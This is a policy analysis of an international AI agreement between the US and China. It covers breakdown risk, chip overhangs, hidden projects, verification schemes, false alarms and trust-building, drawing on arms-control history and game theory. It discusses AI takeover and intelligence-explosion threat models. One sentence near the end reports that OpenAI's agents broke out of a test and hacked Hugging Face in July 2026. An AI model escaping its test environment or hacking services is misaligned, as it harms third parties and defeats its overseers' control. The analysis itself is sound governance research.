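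In Kokotajlo's example of a breakdown, the two countries have a conflict over Taiwan and stop letting each other's inspectors in, though neither has yet cheated. Neither can then see whether the other has started racing, so both probably start. He thinks they might also fire missiles at each other's data centres out of fear of what the chips could do, and that this could lead to a world war.

Davidson adds that the number of projects able to run a fast explosion would grow during the 2030s, as more companies and countries acquired the chips. If two projects each had a 1 per cent chance of trying one in any given year, the chance that at least one project tried within ten years would be 18 per cent. With ten such projects, it would be 63 per cent.

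### An even chance of breakdown

The AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 50 per cent chance that the agreement dissolves or badly degrades by 2040, five times its estimate for a hidden project reaching the level of top experts undetected. If these judgements are even roughly right, what happens after a breakdown deserves at least as much attention as hidden projects do.

One of the scenario's authors separately estimated a 35 to 40 per cent risk of failure in the first five years, with wide error bars. About half of that was the risk that the deal would dissolve, and half that it would survive but stop working properly. Combined with the 50 per cent figure, this implies that an agreement still working after five years would have about a 20 per cent chance of failing in the next five. Early failures are less dangerous because fewer chips have accumulated, but after five years the stock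 would already be about 1,000 times its original size.

The overhang may also make a breakdown more likely, since it gives each side a reason to leave the agreement first. The same author thinks smarter lawful AI could offset this by improving the technology for checking compliance. Both effects are hard to measure, but the author guesses that a full halt would be more likely to collapse than Plan A.

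To weigh the risk of a breakdown against that of a hidden project, suppose that freezing the number of chips would raise the chance of a hidden project winning from 10 to 20 per cent, and that the agreement has a 50 per cent chance of breaking down with or without the freeze. If a hidden project's victory counts as a disaster, the freeze is worthwhile only if it makes a race after the breakdown at least 20 percentage points less likely to end in disaster.

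Whether the extra computing power makes a breakdown more dangerous depends on how dangerous the race was without it. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can hardly make things worse. But if the risk is 10 per cent because a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, the extra chips could cause one, and the risk could rise a great deal. The overhang is therefore a stronger objection for people who are fairly optimistic about ordinary AI development than for those who are very pessimistic.

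Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, developers could run many times more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. These AI researchers could improve software without waiting for new factories to make more chips. If so, a freeze would slow a software intelligence explosion but probably not prevent it.

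### What different numbers of chips would do

The AI Futures Project's critics mostly want fewer chips, but they disagree about how many fewer and about what should happen to software. The table starts from 200 million H100e and a hidden project with 500,000. It uses both estimates of how computing power affects speed and assumes that software stays the same.

| Policy | Declared H100e in 2040 | Declared chips for each hidden one | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
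|---|---|---|---|
| Keep adding chips | 2 trillion | 4 million | 14 hours to 4.5 days |
| Freeze the number | 200 million | 400 | 1 year |
| Destroy nine-tenths | 20 million | 40 | 3 to 5 years |

Adding chips to lawful projects makes a hidden project relatively weaker, but it also makes an open breakout faster. Removing chips does the reverse. A hidden project with 500,000 chips falls further behind when others add more, but it does not slow down.

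More production also gives a cheat more chips to steal. If the stock grew a hundredfold by 2033 and a cheat stole only one chip in 10,000, it would have two million H100e, more than the AI Futures Project's median estimate for a whole covert project. Auditors in every chip factory would make such theft difficult, but they would have to account for chips far more accurately than the group expects investigators to account for existing ones.

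### Freezing chips and improving software

Davidson leans towards banning new chips and chip factories at first and improving AI slowly through software, but he isn't sure this is safer, for two reasons. Developers with plenty of chips can use very large models that reason in readable words, while software progress might push them towards smaller models whose reasoning people can't follow. Better software also leaks to hidden projects more easily than chips do.

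The leaks could be serious. To match a 10,000-fold increase in chips over ten years, the lawful projects' software would have to become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. If all those efficiency gains leaked, a hidden project could make up for a 30-fold shortage of chips in 3.7 years. It would take 5.6 years if two-thirds leaked, and about 27 years if 14 per cent did, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate for when researchers are not allowed to leave the site. Davidson's approach therefore depends on much stricter secrecy than Plan A allows, or on much slower progress.

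Like Plan A, he favours algorithms that need very large clusters. He also suggests designing lawful software and chips together so that the software runs badly on the older chips a hidden project would have. Neither measure would do much to slow an open breakout, because the defector would have the right chips.

He argues mainly that governments can change their minds more easily if they start with software. If they can't make such AI safe, they can build more chips, though this takes time. If they start by adding chips and then discover that they can't detect a breakout fast enough, they would have to destroy data centres and factories that had become enormously valuable, and companies and voters would resist.

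The best reply is that better algorithms also make a breakdown more dangerous, and nobody can destroy them. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the authors defended progress through chips on the condition that the agreement is reversible. Governments can blow up a data centre, but a method that thousands of people know will still be available if the agreement fails. Davidson would answer that software should advance slowly enough that few such methods accumulate.

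A staff member at Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, worked on the scenario and prefers a related approach. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips but not research on algorithms, on the theory that a shortage of chips would slow that research too. This might gain 15 to 30 years on its own. Regulators would not have to judge every research paper, but the approach depends on new algorithms taking a lot of computing power to discover, which is one of the least certain points in the debate.

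### Taking the chip industry apart

Another participant in the discussion would go further and dismantle the industry. Governments would destroy many of the existing chips, the most advanced factories, the machines that print the finest circuits, and the equipment that makes those machines. They would also break up the teams that know how to build them. The participant expects that if the agreement later collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training leading AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive the agreement.

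The participant doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than about half, and trusts governments more to control physical objects such as factories. The proposal would deal with the overhang better than any policy that keeps the factories running. But the more declared chips governments destroy, the more useful a hidden cluster becomes, which is why one of Plan A's authors raised the case of a covert project with 100,000 chips.

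The participant answered that espionage would have a more than 70 per cent chance of finding such a project, and that governments which had just blown up their own factories would very likely bomb it. Destroying something so valuable would be good evidence that a government meant what it said. But espionage would still have up to a 30 per cent chance of missing the project, so the argument also relies on hidden chips wearing out and on it being hard for a lone AI to seize power without robots.

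The cost would be huge. The participant first thought the stock-market crash would be at most twice as bad as the one Plan A would cause, but revised this to between two and three times after others argued that delaying growth for a century costs far more than delaying it for a decade. The participant still thinks the initial crash and the industry's outcry would be a comparable political barrier for both plans.

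### Stopping everything

A full halt stops lawful software from advancing, but it prevents an overhang only if it also limits chips. If factories keep making chips, a breakout becomes faster every year, as in Gan's model of a pause during which both countries keep adding them. If the halt froze chips too and the agreement then failed, the world would be roughly where it was when the halt began. However, any hidden project that survived the halt would have a growing lead over lawful ones.

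Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, has, like the researchers at MIRI, called for a pause, which he wants to last until alignment and security are much better. The AI Futures Project treats a halt as a serious alternative that might be better than its own plan, Plan A. Its main objection is that governments would have little to show for the time if the agreement collapsed after, say, three years. Under Plan A, increasingly capable AI would have spent those years helping with safety research.

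Some supporters of a halt reply that safety research mainly needs insights that current AI is not on track to supply, and that bringing AI closer to a dangerous level makes any later mistake worse. If they are right, Plan A accepts the overhang for little benefit. But if expert-level AI turns out to be very good at safety research, a few years of its help could be worth a faster race afterwards.

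### Destroying the new chips if the agreement fails

Plan A addresses this danger by making the growth in computing power reversible. If the agreement collapses, the two countries destroy the data centres they have built since it began, returning each to the number of chips it had before. Kokotajlo calls this a fail-safe and says Plan A could work without it, but at greater risk.

If it works, Plan A gets the advantages of having more chips while the agreement lasts and fewer chips afterwards. Davidson's doubts about whether a government would really do it therefore also cast doubt on whether Plan A can deal with the overhang.

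Even complete destruction would not restore the world of 2030, because the algorithms would survive. If governments had held software progress to 1.5-fold a year, after ten years the old chips could do the work of about 58 times as many. If better software speeds up research as much as extra chips do, an explosion would still be 7 to 17 times faster than before the agreement. Ten years of safety research would also survive, and might make the race less dangerous even though it was faster.

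Governments could also base the number of chips they allow on how quickly they can react. Suppose they need 30 days to detect a breakout, agree on a response and carry it out, and want an explosion to take at least 60 days to leave some margin. If an explosion would have taken a year in 2030, they can accept one about six times faster. That allows the stock of chips to grow about 13-fold on the estimate Davidson cites, or 44-fold on Kokotajlo's.

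At the scenario's growth rate, the world would pass these limits 1.5 to 2.5 years after the agreement began. Governments that stopped adding chips at that point would still have time to react to an open breakout. But for the rest of the decade, lawful AI could improve only through better algorithms, which a hidden project can copy.

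## Does checking on each other build trust or wear it down?

Governments that want to be able to stop a breakout within 30 days have to watch each other's data centres constantly for as long as the agreement lasts. This monitoring could build trust between them or make them more suspicious.

The hopeful view is that verification lets rivals cooperate without trusting each other, because each can see whether the other is complying. It also builds a record that can give them reason to trust each other. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and its monitors raise an alarm each year for 90 per cent of cheats and 10 per cent of innocent countries. A year without an alarm lowers the government's estimate of that chance to 10 per cent, and a second lowers it to about 1 per cent. However, a rival that has found a reliable way to fool the monitors will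 pass every year, so a long clean record is better evidence against clumsy cheating than against careful cheating.

The pessimistic view is that checks wear down trust because inspectors see much more than compliance. A government that prepares to punish a cheat must also work out how to destroy its rival's data centres, just as it would before an attack. Hidden chips kept only as insurance look like a covert project. Whether checks build trust depends mostly on how much they reveal besides compliance and on how governments respond to false alarms.

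### Inspections that reveal too much

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016 and rarely agree to spend less. Each may fear that the others would cheat in secret. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse because inspectors would also learn how to defeat the state they inspect.

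In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. For a deal to work, the monitoring must be good enough to make secret arming not worth the risk. But it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

For example, suppose that deterring a cheat requires a 60 per cent chance of detection, and that the host can safely allow enough access for a 75 per cent chance. Any level of access in that range will work. If the host can safely allow only enough for 50 per cent, a deal that would benefit both sides is impossible unless satellites and spies can detect enough without the host's help. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships, which spies could see in the dockyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because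 they would have shown how weak it was.

Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other country would see any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. This assumes that complying does not weaken a country's ability to respond. A country that had dismantled its chip factories under a halt agreement could not simply resume where it had left off.

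Iraq shows how badly inspections can go. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Inspectors wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam therefore had good reason to obstruct inspectors even when he had no weapons to hide. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

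Negotiations over medium-range nuclear missiles went better. In the early 1980s the United States demanded the right to inspect Soviet missile facilities at any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself, because they would expose secrets such as its stealth technology. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed a sensor at a single factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the forbidden type, without revealing the design of the others. Both sides signed the treaty in 1987, knowing the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

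An AI agreement would face both kinds of problem. Monitoring a declared data centre resembles monitoring the missile factory, while searching for an undeclared one might require entry to a military base or a palace. However, inspectors searching for a large cluster could look for heavy cables, transformers and cooling equipment without reading any documents, and the host could cover almost everything else. They would have to look much more closely if the host had scattered its chips among many small sites.

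### Silos, fermenters and data centres

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines 24 military technologies to find out why some are easier to control than others. It considers how easily an observer can distinguish military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access reveals more unrelated information when the technology is widely used.

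Missiles in silos are among the easiest weapons to verify. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, largely because the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the military. By the early 1970s military missiles were in silos, while civilian rockets had become larger and still took off from well-known sites above ground. American analysts could tell the two apart, so the United States stopped demanding inspections. Watching the silos also revealed little about the rest of the Soviet armed forces, because long-range rockets had only a few uses.

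Biotechnology is much harder to inspect. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Inspectors therefore need a lot of access, which could expose those secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. The only agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no standing inspection system. Civilian and military nuclear reactors also look much alike, but countries accept inspections of them because these reveal little about their tanks or aircraft.

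Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, is less pessimistic. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he places large data centres somewhere between silos and biotechnology. The centres are visible industrial sites that need a lot of power and depend on a few suppliers, but the same chips may serve customers, spies and the military.

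Vaynman and Volpe reach a different conclusion from Daley partly because they consider a different kind of agreement. They are mainly concerned with military uses of AI, which an inspector could identify only by examining the software, while Daley considers an agreement to declare large training runs in advance. The halt agreement and Plan A both require inspectors to count chips in known buildings, which is a bit like counting silos, and to check what the chips are doing, which is more like inspecting a fermenter.

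The second task will become more sensitive as AI spreads through the economy. In Plan A's scenario, AI does most of the work by the mid-2030s, so a monitor inside a data centre could learn something about almost every company and government department. Each country could reduce this risk by doing its military computing in separate buildings with few chips. Plan A's open research also helps, because inspectors can't steal research that companies have already published.

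Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could instead agree on how to behave with AI, without restricting its development. They acknowledge that a government could then respond to a violation only after it had caused damage, which would be too late if the violation was building superintelligence.

### Three inspections a year or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

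Science alone could not settle the matter, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose instruments recorded 100 ambiguous tremors a year, and ten of them were secret tests. Three visits to randomly chosen sites would have a 27 per cent chance of exposing at least one test, and seven visits would have a 53 per cent chance. If only one tremor was a test, the chances would be 3 and 7 per cent. A geologist could improve these estimates but could not tell a president whether 53 per cent was enough. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not restrict underground tests.

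Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. The capability of instruments and the difficulty of evasion limit what anyone can reasonably claim, but politicians decide what counts as "adequate" verification and can exploit real uncertainty. For example, a country could muffle an underground test by setting off the bomb in a huge cavity. Opponents of a test ban treated this possibility as reason enough to reject one, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do secretly. Both sides used technical arguments, but neither side's standard followed from the science alone.

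Opponents of an AI agreement could raise objections based on better algorithms, scattered chips or smaller training runs. Some of these objections would be correct, which would make it harder to tell when someone was raising them only to block a deal.

Daley argues that these problems feed each other:

1. A government fears what the monitors could learn, so it restricts their access.
2. The restrictions leave its rival less certain about compliance.
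3. Officials and politicians in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks.
4. The stricter checks threaten more secrets, and the first government becomes more fearful.

Better AI analysis can detect more cheating from the same data, but it can also extract more secrets. For example, a series of harmless-looking compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst compares them with the laboratory's electricity use and hiring. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with a better system. A government may therefore refuse a monitor that is good at detecting cheating because it could also expose secrets.

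Daley argues this from history, and nobody has yet observed the loop in an AI agreement. The missile talks of the 1980s suggest that the loop can also run in reverse. The United States reduced its demands, and Soviet leaders concluded that their own military's secrecy was hiding incompetence more than strength. Each side then found the other's terms easier to accept.

### Why a flagged partner is probably innocent

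Suppose that 5 per cent of partners in agreements cheat, and that monitoring flags 90 per cent of the cheats and 10 per cent of the innocent. Out of 1,000 partners, the results would be:

| | Cheating | Complying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged partners, or about 32 per cent, are cheating. The monitor correctly classifies about 90 per cent of both cheats and innocent partners, but there are 19 times as many innocent partners, so most flags are false. The checks are far more useful for reassurance, since fewer than 1 per cent of unflagged partners are cheating.

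If a suspicious government starts out believing that 30 per cent of partners cheat, it should conclude from the same alarm that the flagged partner is 79 per cent likely to be guilty. Two governments can therefore see the same satellite picture, reason correctly and disagree about what it shows. If they already distrust each other, they can mistake a monitor's honest error for proof of cheating.

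False alarms would also be common over the life of an agreement. If an innocent country has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, it has a 65 per cent chance of at least one in ten years. With two innocent countries, the chance that at least one is flagged in that time is 88 per cent.

Reducing false alarms makes a flag more reliable than catching more cheats does. If monitors flagged 99 per cent of cheats instead of 90, a flagged partner would still be only 34 per cent likely to be guilty. If they instead flagged 1 per cent of innocent partners rather than 10, that likelihood would be 83 per cent. It would be 81 per cent if a second check with the original error rates also flagged the partner, provided that the two checks made independent mistakes. But a new aluminium smelter could look suspicious both to a satellite analyst and to someone studying electricity use, so the second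 check should look for something different, such as cooling equipment inside the building.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. If a government punishes every flagged partner, a partner that complies still has a 10 per cent chance of being punished, and one that cheats has a 90 per cent chance. Cheating therefore adds only 80 percentage points to the risk, so the threat deters cheating only as much as an 80 per cent chance of punishment would if monitors never flagged compliant partners.

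### Punishing a partner that has done nothing wrong

If a government ignores alarms because most are false, a rival that knows this can cheat freely. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analysed this problem for firms that secretly agree to keep prices high by limiting production.

Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price may mean a firm has cheated by producing too much, or just that customers are buying less. In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed time and then resume cooperating. No firm cheats, and every firm knows this, but price wars still break out when demand is weak. The firms go through with them because if they didn't, cheating would become profitable.

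The payoffs used earlier show how much two governments could lose from this. Each side gets 4 a year if both comply and 2 if both cheat, while a side that cheats alone gets 5. Each government values a payoff next year at 90 per cent of the same payoff this year. Suppose that an alarm follows 10 per cent of years in which both sides comply and 90 per cent of years in which one side cheats.

| Response to an alarm | Total value to each side |
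|---|---|
| None, so both cheat | 20 |
| Suspend the agreement for a year | 38.3 |
| End it for good | 30.5 |
| Never needed, because monitoring is perfect | 40 |

In this example, a one-year suspension is enough to deter cheating, because a side that cheats loses about 1.3 from the extra risk and gains only 1. False alarms then reduce the two sides' gains from cooperation by about 8 per cent. If every alarm ended the agreement permanently, that loss would be 47 per cent, and the agreement would last ten years on average even if nobody cheated.

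More drastic punishments can do more harm than the agreement does good. Suppose an alarm leads the two governments to destroy each other's data centres, and each loses 40. If a false alarm caused this once every 20 years on average, each side would lose an average of 2 a year, which is everything it gains by complying. Threats like Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction are therefore useful only if the governments reserve them for very strong evidence.

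A temporary suspension also has to be safe. Firms in a price war lose some profit, but two countries that spent a year developing AI without limits might build superintelligence. The gradual shutdown of lawful chips described earlier would be safer because it leaves the ban in force.

Green and Porter note that firms do best by giving up a little profit in normal times, because cheating is then less tempting and they need fewer and shorter price wars. Similarly, a slightly looser limit on AI might lead to fewer confrontations than the limit both governments would choose if each could see everything the other was doing.

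People may not be this restrained. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports a laboratory test of the theory, and permanent price wars described the players' behaviour better than temporary ones. Governments might also find it hard to forgive an unexplained alarm, so an agreement should fix the length of a suspension in advance.

### Concessions that a hostile state would not make

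A trustworthy government can't prove its intentions by promising to comply, because a cheat would make the same promise. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that it can prove them by making a concession that a hostile state would lose too much by making. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain his model and test it in a laboratory.

Two states interact twice, first over something fairly small and then over the main issue. Neither knows whether the other is trustworthy or hostile. Their payoffs on the main issue are:

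| What the state and its rival do | Trustworthy state | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| The state cheats alone | 1 | 2 |
| Both cheat | 0 | 0 |
| The state cooperates alone | −1 | −1 |

The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by s, the size of the first issue compared with the main one. Let t be the chance that the rival is trustworthy.

A hostile state could cooperate in the first round to win the other side's trust and then betray it on the main issue. This isn't worthwhile if s is at least 2t, because the state gives up too much in the first round. A trustworthy state will still risk cooperating if s is no more than 2t/(1 − 2t), or for any s if t is at least a half. When both conditions hold, only trustworthy states cooperate in the first round, so each side learns whether the other is trustworthy.

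If t is one in three, the first issue can be anywhere from 0.67 to 2 times as important as the main one. If t is one in ten, the range is only 0.2 to 0.25. Kydd's central result is that a suitable first step exists however little the two sides trust each other. But when trust is low, that step has to be small and fall within a narrow range, and no government can measure the stakes that precisely.

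Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play the game for small sums of money. Cooperation in the first round was a better sign of trustworthiness when the first issue mattered more. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when the first issue was a fifth as important as the main one, and nearly 85 per cent when it was twice as important. But even with a first issue of moderate importance, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate on the main issue 60 to 80 per cent of the time when players began with a one-in-three chance of facing a trustworthy partner. Governments have more information than students in a laboratory, but they also have much more to lose from misplaced trust.

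Mikhail Gorbachev took steps of this kind at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks.

Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own AI companies first and then invite China to match it. That would set back a government determined to win the race. But he also thinks that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, which build on their work. If he is right, the step would be safer for the United States but weaker evidence of its intentions.

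The possibility of secret projects makes some concessions less convincing. A government with a hidden cluster might happily destroy its declared chips if its rival promised to do the same, because its hidden chips would then matter more. Letting foreign inspectors interview its leading AI researchers, or visit unfamiliar buildings at short notice, would be much riskier for such a government, so these concessions are better evidence of good faith.

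### Checks that also protect the innocent

Monitoring that reveals only whether a country is complying would deter cheats and give honest governments less to fear. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues say they think that, after a few years of serious work, countries could verify rules about what data centres compute. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small data centres and that militaries will use AI for secret work.

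One proposed scheme installs simple monitoring hardware in each data centre and uses a separate data centre that both sides have checked. Computers there could examine confidential records without showing them to anyone, then report whether the owner had kept the rules. They would need to examine only a sample of the records. If 1 per cent were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false record about 95 per cent of the time, even if there were a million records.

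A weekly "yes" or "no" carries at most 52 bits of information a year, about enough to store a six-letter word. But a rival can combine the answers with satellite pictures and intelligence reports, and a "no" would immediately lead to demands for more access. Both countries would also have to trust the equipment, and the Iraqi inspections show that an intelligence agency may infiltrate a supposedly neutral monitor. Daley calls it conjecture that a monitoring system could confirm compliance without revealing secrets when a government is trying to defeat the system. The method also works only for declared data centres.

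The two governments could test such equipment together before they agree on any limits. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing ideas for detecting nuclear explosions, and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests used them. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially. Each side would try to fool the equipment and to extract secrets from it. If the equipment passed, both sides would have better reason to expect it to catch a cheat and protect an honest country's secrets. The tests would also show a future cheat the equipment's weaknesses, so Daley would publish the conclusions and keep the most sensitive methods within a trusted panel.

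Procedures for challenging a suspicious site help honest countries too. Most flagged partners in the earlier example are innocent, so a quick visit will usually clear them. The accuser might still use visits for spying or harassment, so the host will want to limit them, as Khrushchev did. But a fixed quota invites cheating once it runs out. Charging the accuser for visits that find nothing might discourage frivolous requests without a quota, as long as the charge was too small to deter serious ones.

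A channel for reporting incidents, like the one the United States and China announced in September 2026, could stop some alarms from becoming accusations. A government could use it to explain a sudden rise in electricity use or warn that its monitoring equipment was about to go offline. The channel does little to deter a cheat, who can use it to lie. Soviet officials, for example, lied about the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk by blaming tainted meat. Still, if a government lied repeatedly, the other side would have claims to check.

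Other measures deter cheating but reduce trust. If a government secretly plants malicious software in its rival's data centres, it may be better able to punish cheating, but the rival will treat the software as an attack if it finds it. A shut-off mechanism that both sides have agreed on and inspected is less frightening, though also easier to prepare against. Hidden reserves of chips cause a similar problem. If each country keeps its reserve in a sealed building that the other can check, both still have some insurance and less reason to suspect each other of running a secret project.

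### Allies who spied on each other

Kokotajlo compares the relationship he wants between the United States and China to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. The two allies had been close to enemies before, as the Soviet Union had cooperated with Nazi Germany and attacked Poland and Finland. Once they were fighting the same war, their officials were in constant contact about plans and supplies, while the Soviet Union was also spying on the Manhattan Project.

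In Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says that under Plan A, hundreds of officials in each government would talk to each other all the time, rather than the two sides just signing a treaty and going home. This could make false alarms less dangerous, because an American official worried about a Chinese data centre could call somebody who knew what was happening there. The officials would not have to trust each other completely, and each government would presumably keep spying.

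The comparison also shows how fragile such cooperation can be, since the alliance broke down within a few years of Germany's defeat. In September 1945 a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa defected with evidence of a spy ring, and the exposure of atomic spies added to Western distrust. The allies had cooperated despite the spying because they needed to defeat Hitler. The United States and China would need to fear uncontrolled AI about as much as the allies feared Hitler, for much longer, and without the visible threat of an enemy army.

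Espionage did not always damage later cooperation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the spy satellites each used to check compliance with their arms treaties. Each could then count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors. An AI agreement could similarly protect satellites that look for hidden data centres, but governments are unlikely to tolerate spies who steal their algorithms or the weights of their best models.

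## What changes when the sides are unequal or there are more than two?

Most of the examples so far gave both governments the same payoffs and the same chance of catching a cheat. But the United States is ahead of China in AI, its press and companies are more open, and many other countries own AI chips. These facts affect who would sign an agreement and who would keep to it.

### Signing and complying are separate decisions

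A government decides whether to sign an agreement by comparing it with having no agreement, and later decides whether to comply by comparing complying with cheating. A deal can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a government expects 30 points without an agreement. If it would get 50 by complying with a deal and 60 by cheating, it will sign and then cheat. If it would get 20 by complying and 10 by cheating, it would comply if forced to join, but it won't sign voluntarily.

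The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has had both problems. India never signed, because it could join only as a country without nuclear weapons. Iraq signed and then ran a secret enrichment programme.

Inequality makes it harder to pass both tests at once. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 points in total, and its terms divide them between a leader and a follower. Without the agreement, the leader expects 60 and the follower 20, because they lose the other 20 by racing. By signing and cheating, the leader would expect 45 and the follower 35, after allowing for the risk of discovery.

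| Leader's share | Follower's share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | The leader refuses to sign |
| 62 | 38 | Both sign and comply |
| 70 | 30 | The follower signs and cheats |

A leader that foresees the cheating in the last row won't sign either. So a deal works only if it gives the leader between 60 and 65 points. If better inspections cut the value of cheating to 20, the leader's share can be anywhere between 60 and 80. If worse inspections raise it to 45, no deal works, because the leader wants at least 60 and the follower at least 45.

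Friedman argues that verification can't produce a bargain if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. That is true of the equal split in this example, which the leader rejects however good the inspectors are. But verification still matters a lot, because it determines how many of the deals both sides would sign they would also keep.

### What the United States would give up

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that under Plan A the United States gives up its lead in algorithms through open research, which he calls a serious concession to China. To compensate, the scenario guarantees the United States more chips than China, so it keeps a lead in computing power. He expects negotiators to adjust the terms until both sides can accept them.

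The American lead in chips would still shrink a lot. About 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States today, according to IFP, an American think tank. Davidson, writing for Forethought, gives these figures for Plan A:

| | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Share of what survives mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) | 80% | 8% | 12% |

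The surviving chips are the pre-deal stocks in cold storage, so the American advantage over China falls from ten to one before the deal to less than two to one in 2040. But everyone has far more computing power by then. If the world's stock grows 10,000-fold, as Davidson projects, the United States ends up with about 4,400 times as much as before the deal and China with 25,000 times as much. This should delight an American president who wants prosperity, but it may not please one who mainly wants to stay ahead of China.

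Davidson worries that if the deal fails and nobody destroys the new data centres, China would enter the race with more than half of America's computing power, the same algorithms and a stronger manufacturing industry. If the two sides did carry out MACD, China would lose most of that computing power but keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. He thinks China might well win in either case, and that a Chinese victory would probably put a single dictator in charge of the world.

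He doesn't consider this a decisive objection, because he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance. But he would like to see versions that do more to preserve the present balance. Those versions come closer to the case in the last row of the earlier table, where a follower stuck in second place signs and then cheats, so they would need better inspections than a deal that treats China more generously.

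An agreement that both sides accept may also stop suiting one of them later. Suppose that by 2040 China could expect 42 points from an open race instead of 20, and the United States 45 instead of 60. China would no longer be satisfied with 38 points. A new division could still suit both, since together they would demand only 87 of the 100 points, but the United States would have to give up more. American leaders can foresee this when they sign, so they may ask for guarantees, which China would later want to renegotiate.

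The United States would have its own temptation. If an American government came to regret sharing its lead, it could restore the old ten-to-one advantage in chips by provoking the mutual destruction of the new data centres. This would be a desperate move, because it would wreck much of the American economy, but Chinese negotiators would probably think of it.

### Why the leader might sign anyway

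Kokotajlo's main reason is the danger of losing control of advanced AI. In the example, if fear of this lowered the value American leaders placed on a race from 60 to 45, they would accept even an equal split.

He has two other arguments for officials who doubt that danger. Other countries might start a war to stop the United States from building superintelligence. And whoever commanded such a system could become a dictator at home, after a struggle between the president and the head of an AI company. He admits that presidents and chief executives are the hardest to persuade, because they might expect to win that struggle. Soldiers, AI company employees and ordinary citizens have much less to gain from it.

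Their views matter because a president can't carry out Plan A alone. As Friedman points out, companies own the American laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts would hear the property disputes, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. A deal that benefits the country as a whole could still fail because it hurts one of these groups.

### Does China think it is losing?

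The AI Futures Project expects China to want a deal because it is behind. In the scenario, the United States has better AI in 2029 and enough extra computing power to keep extending its lead. But Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably don't see things this way today. He suspects they don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side, in which case they would prefer no deal. More incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, might change their minds. They might also realise that they have only a few years to catch up.

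A critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario is less sure that Chinese leaders will come to this conclusion. The critic puts the American lead at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other things. China might catch up, an eight-month lead might not bring dominance, or Chinese leaders might not notice the danger in time. In any of these cases, they would see little reason to accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history.

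Evidence about China's strategy partly supports the critic. Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production and accepts somewhat weaker models until then.

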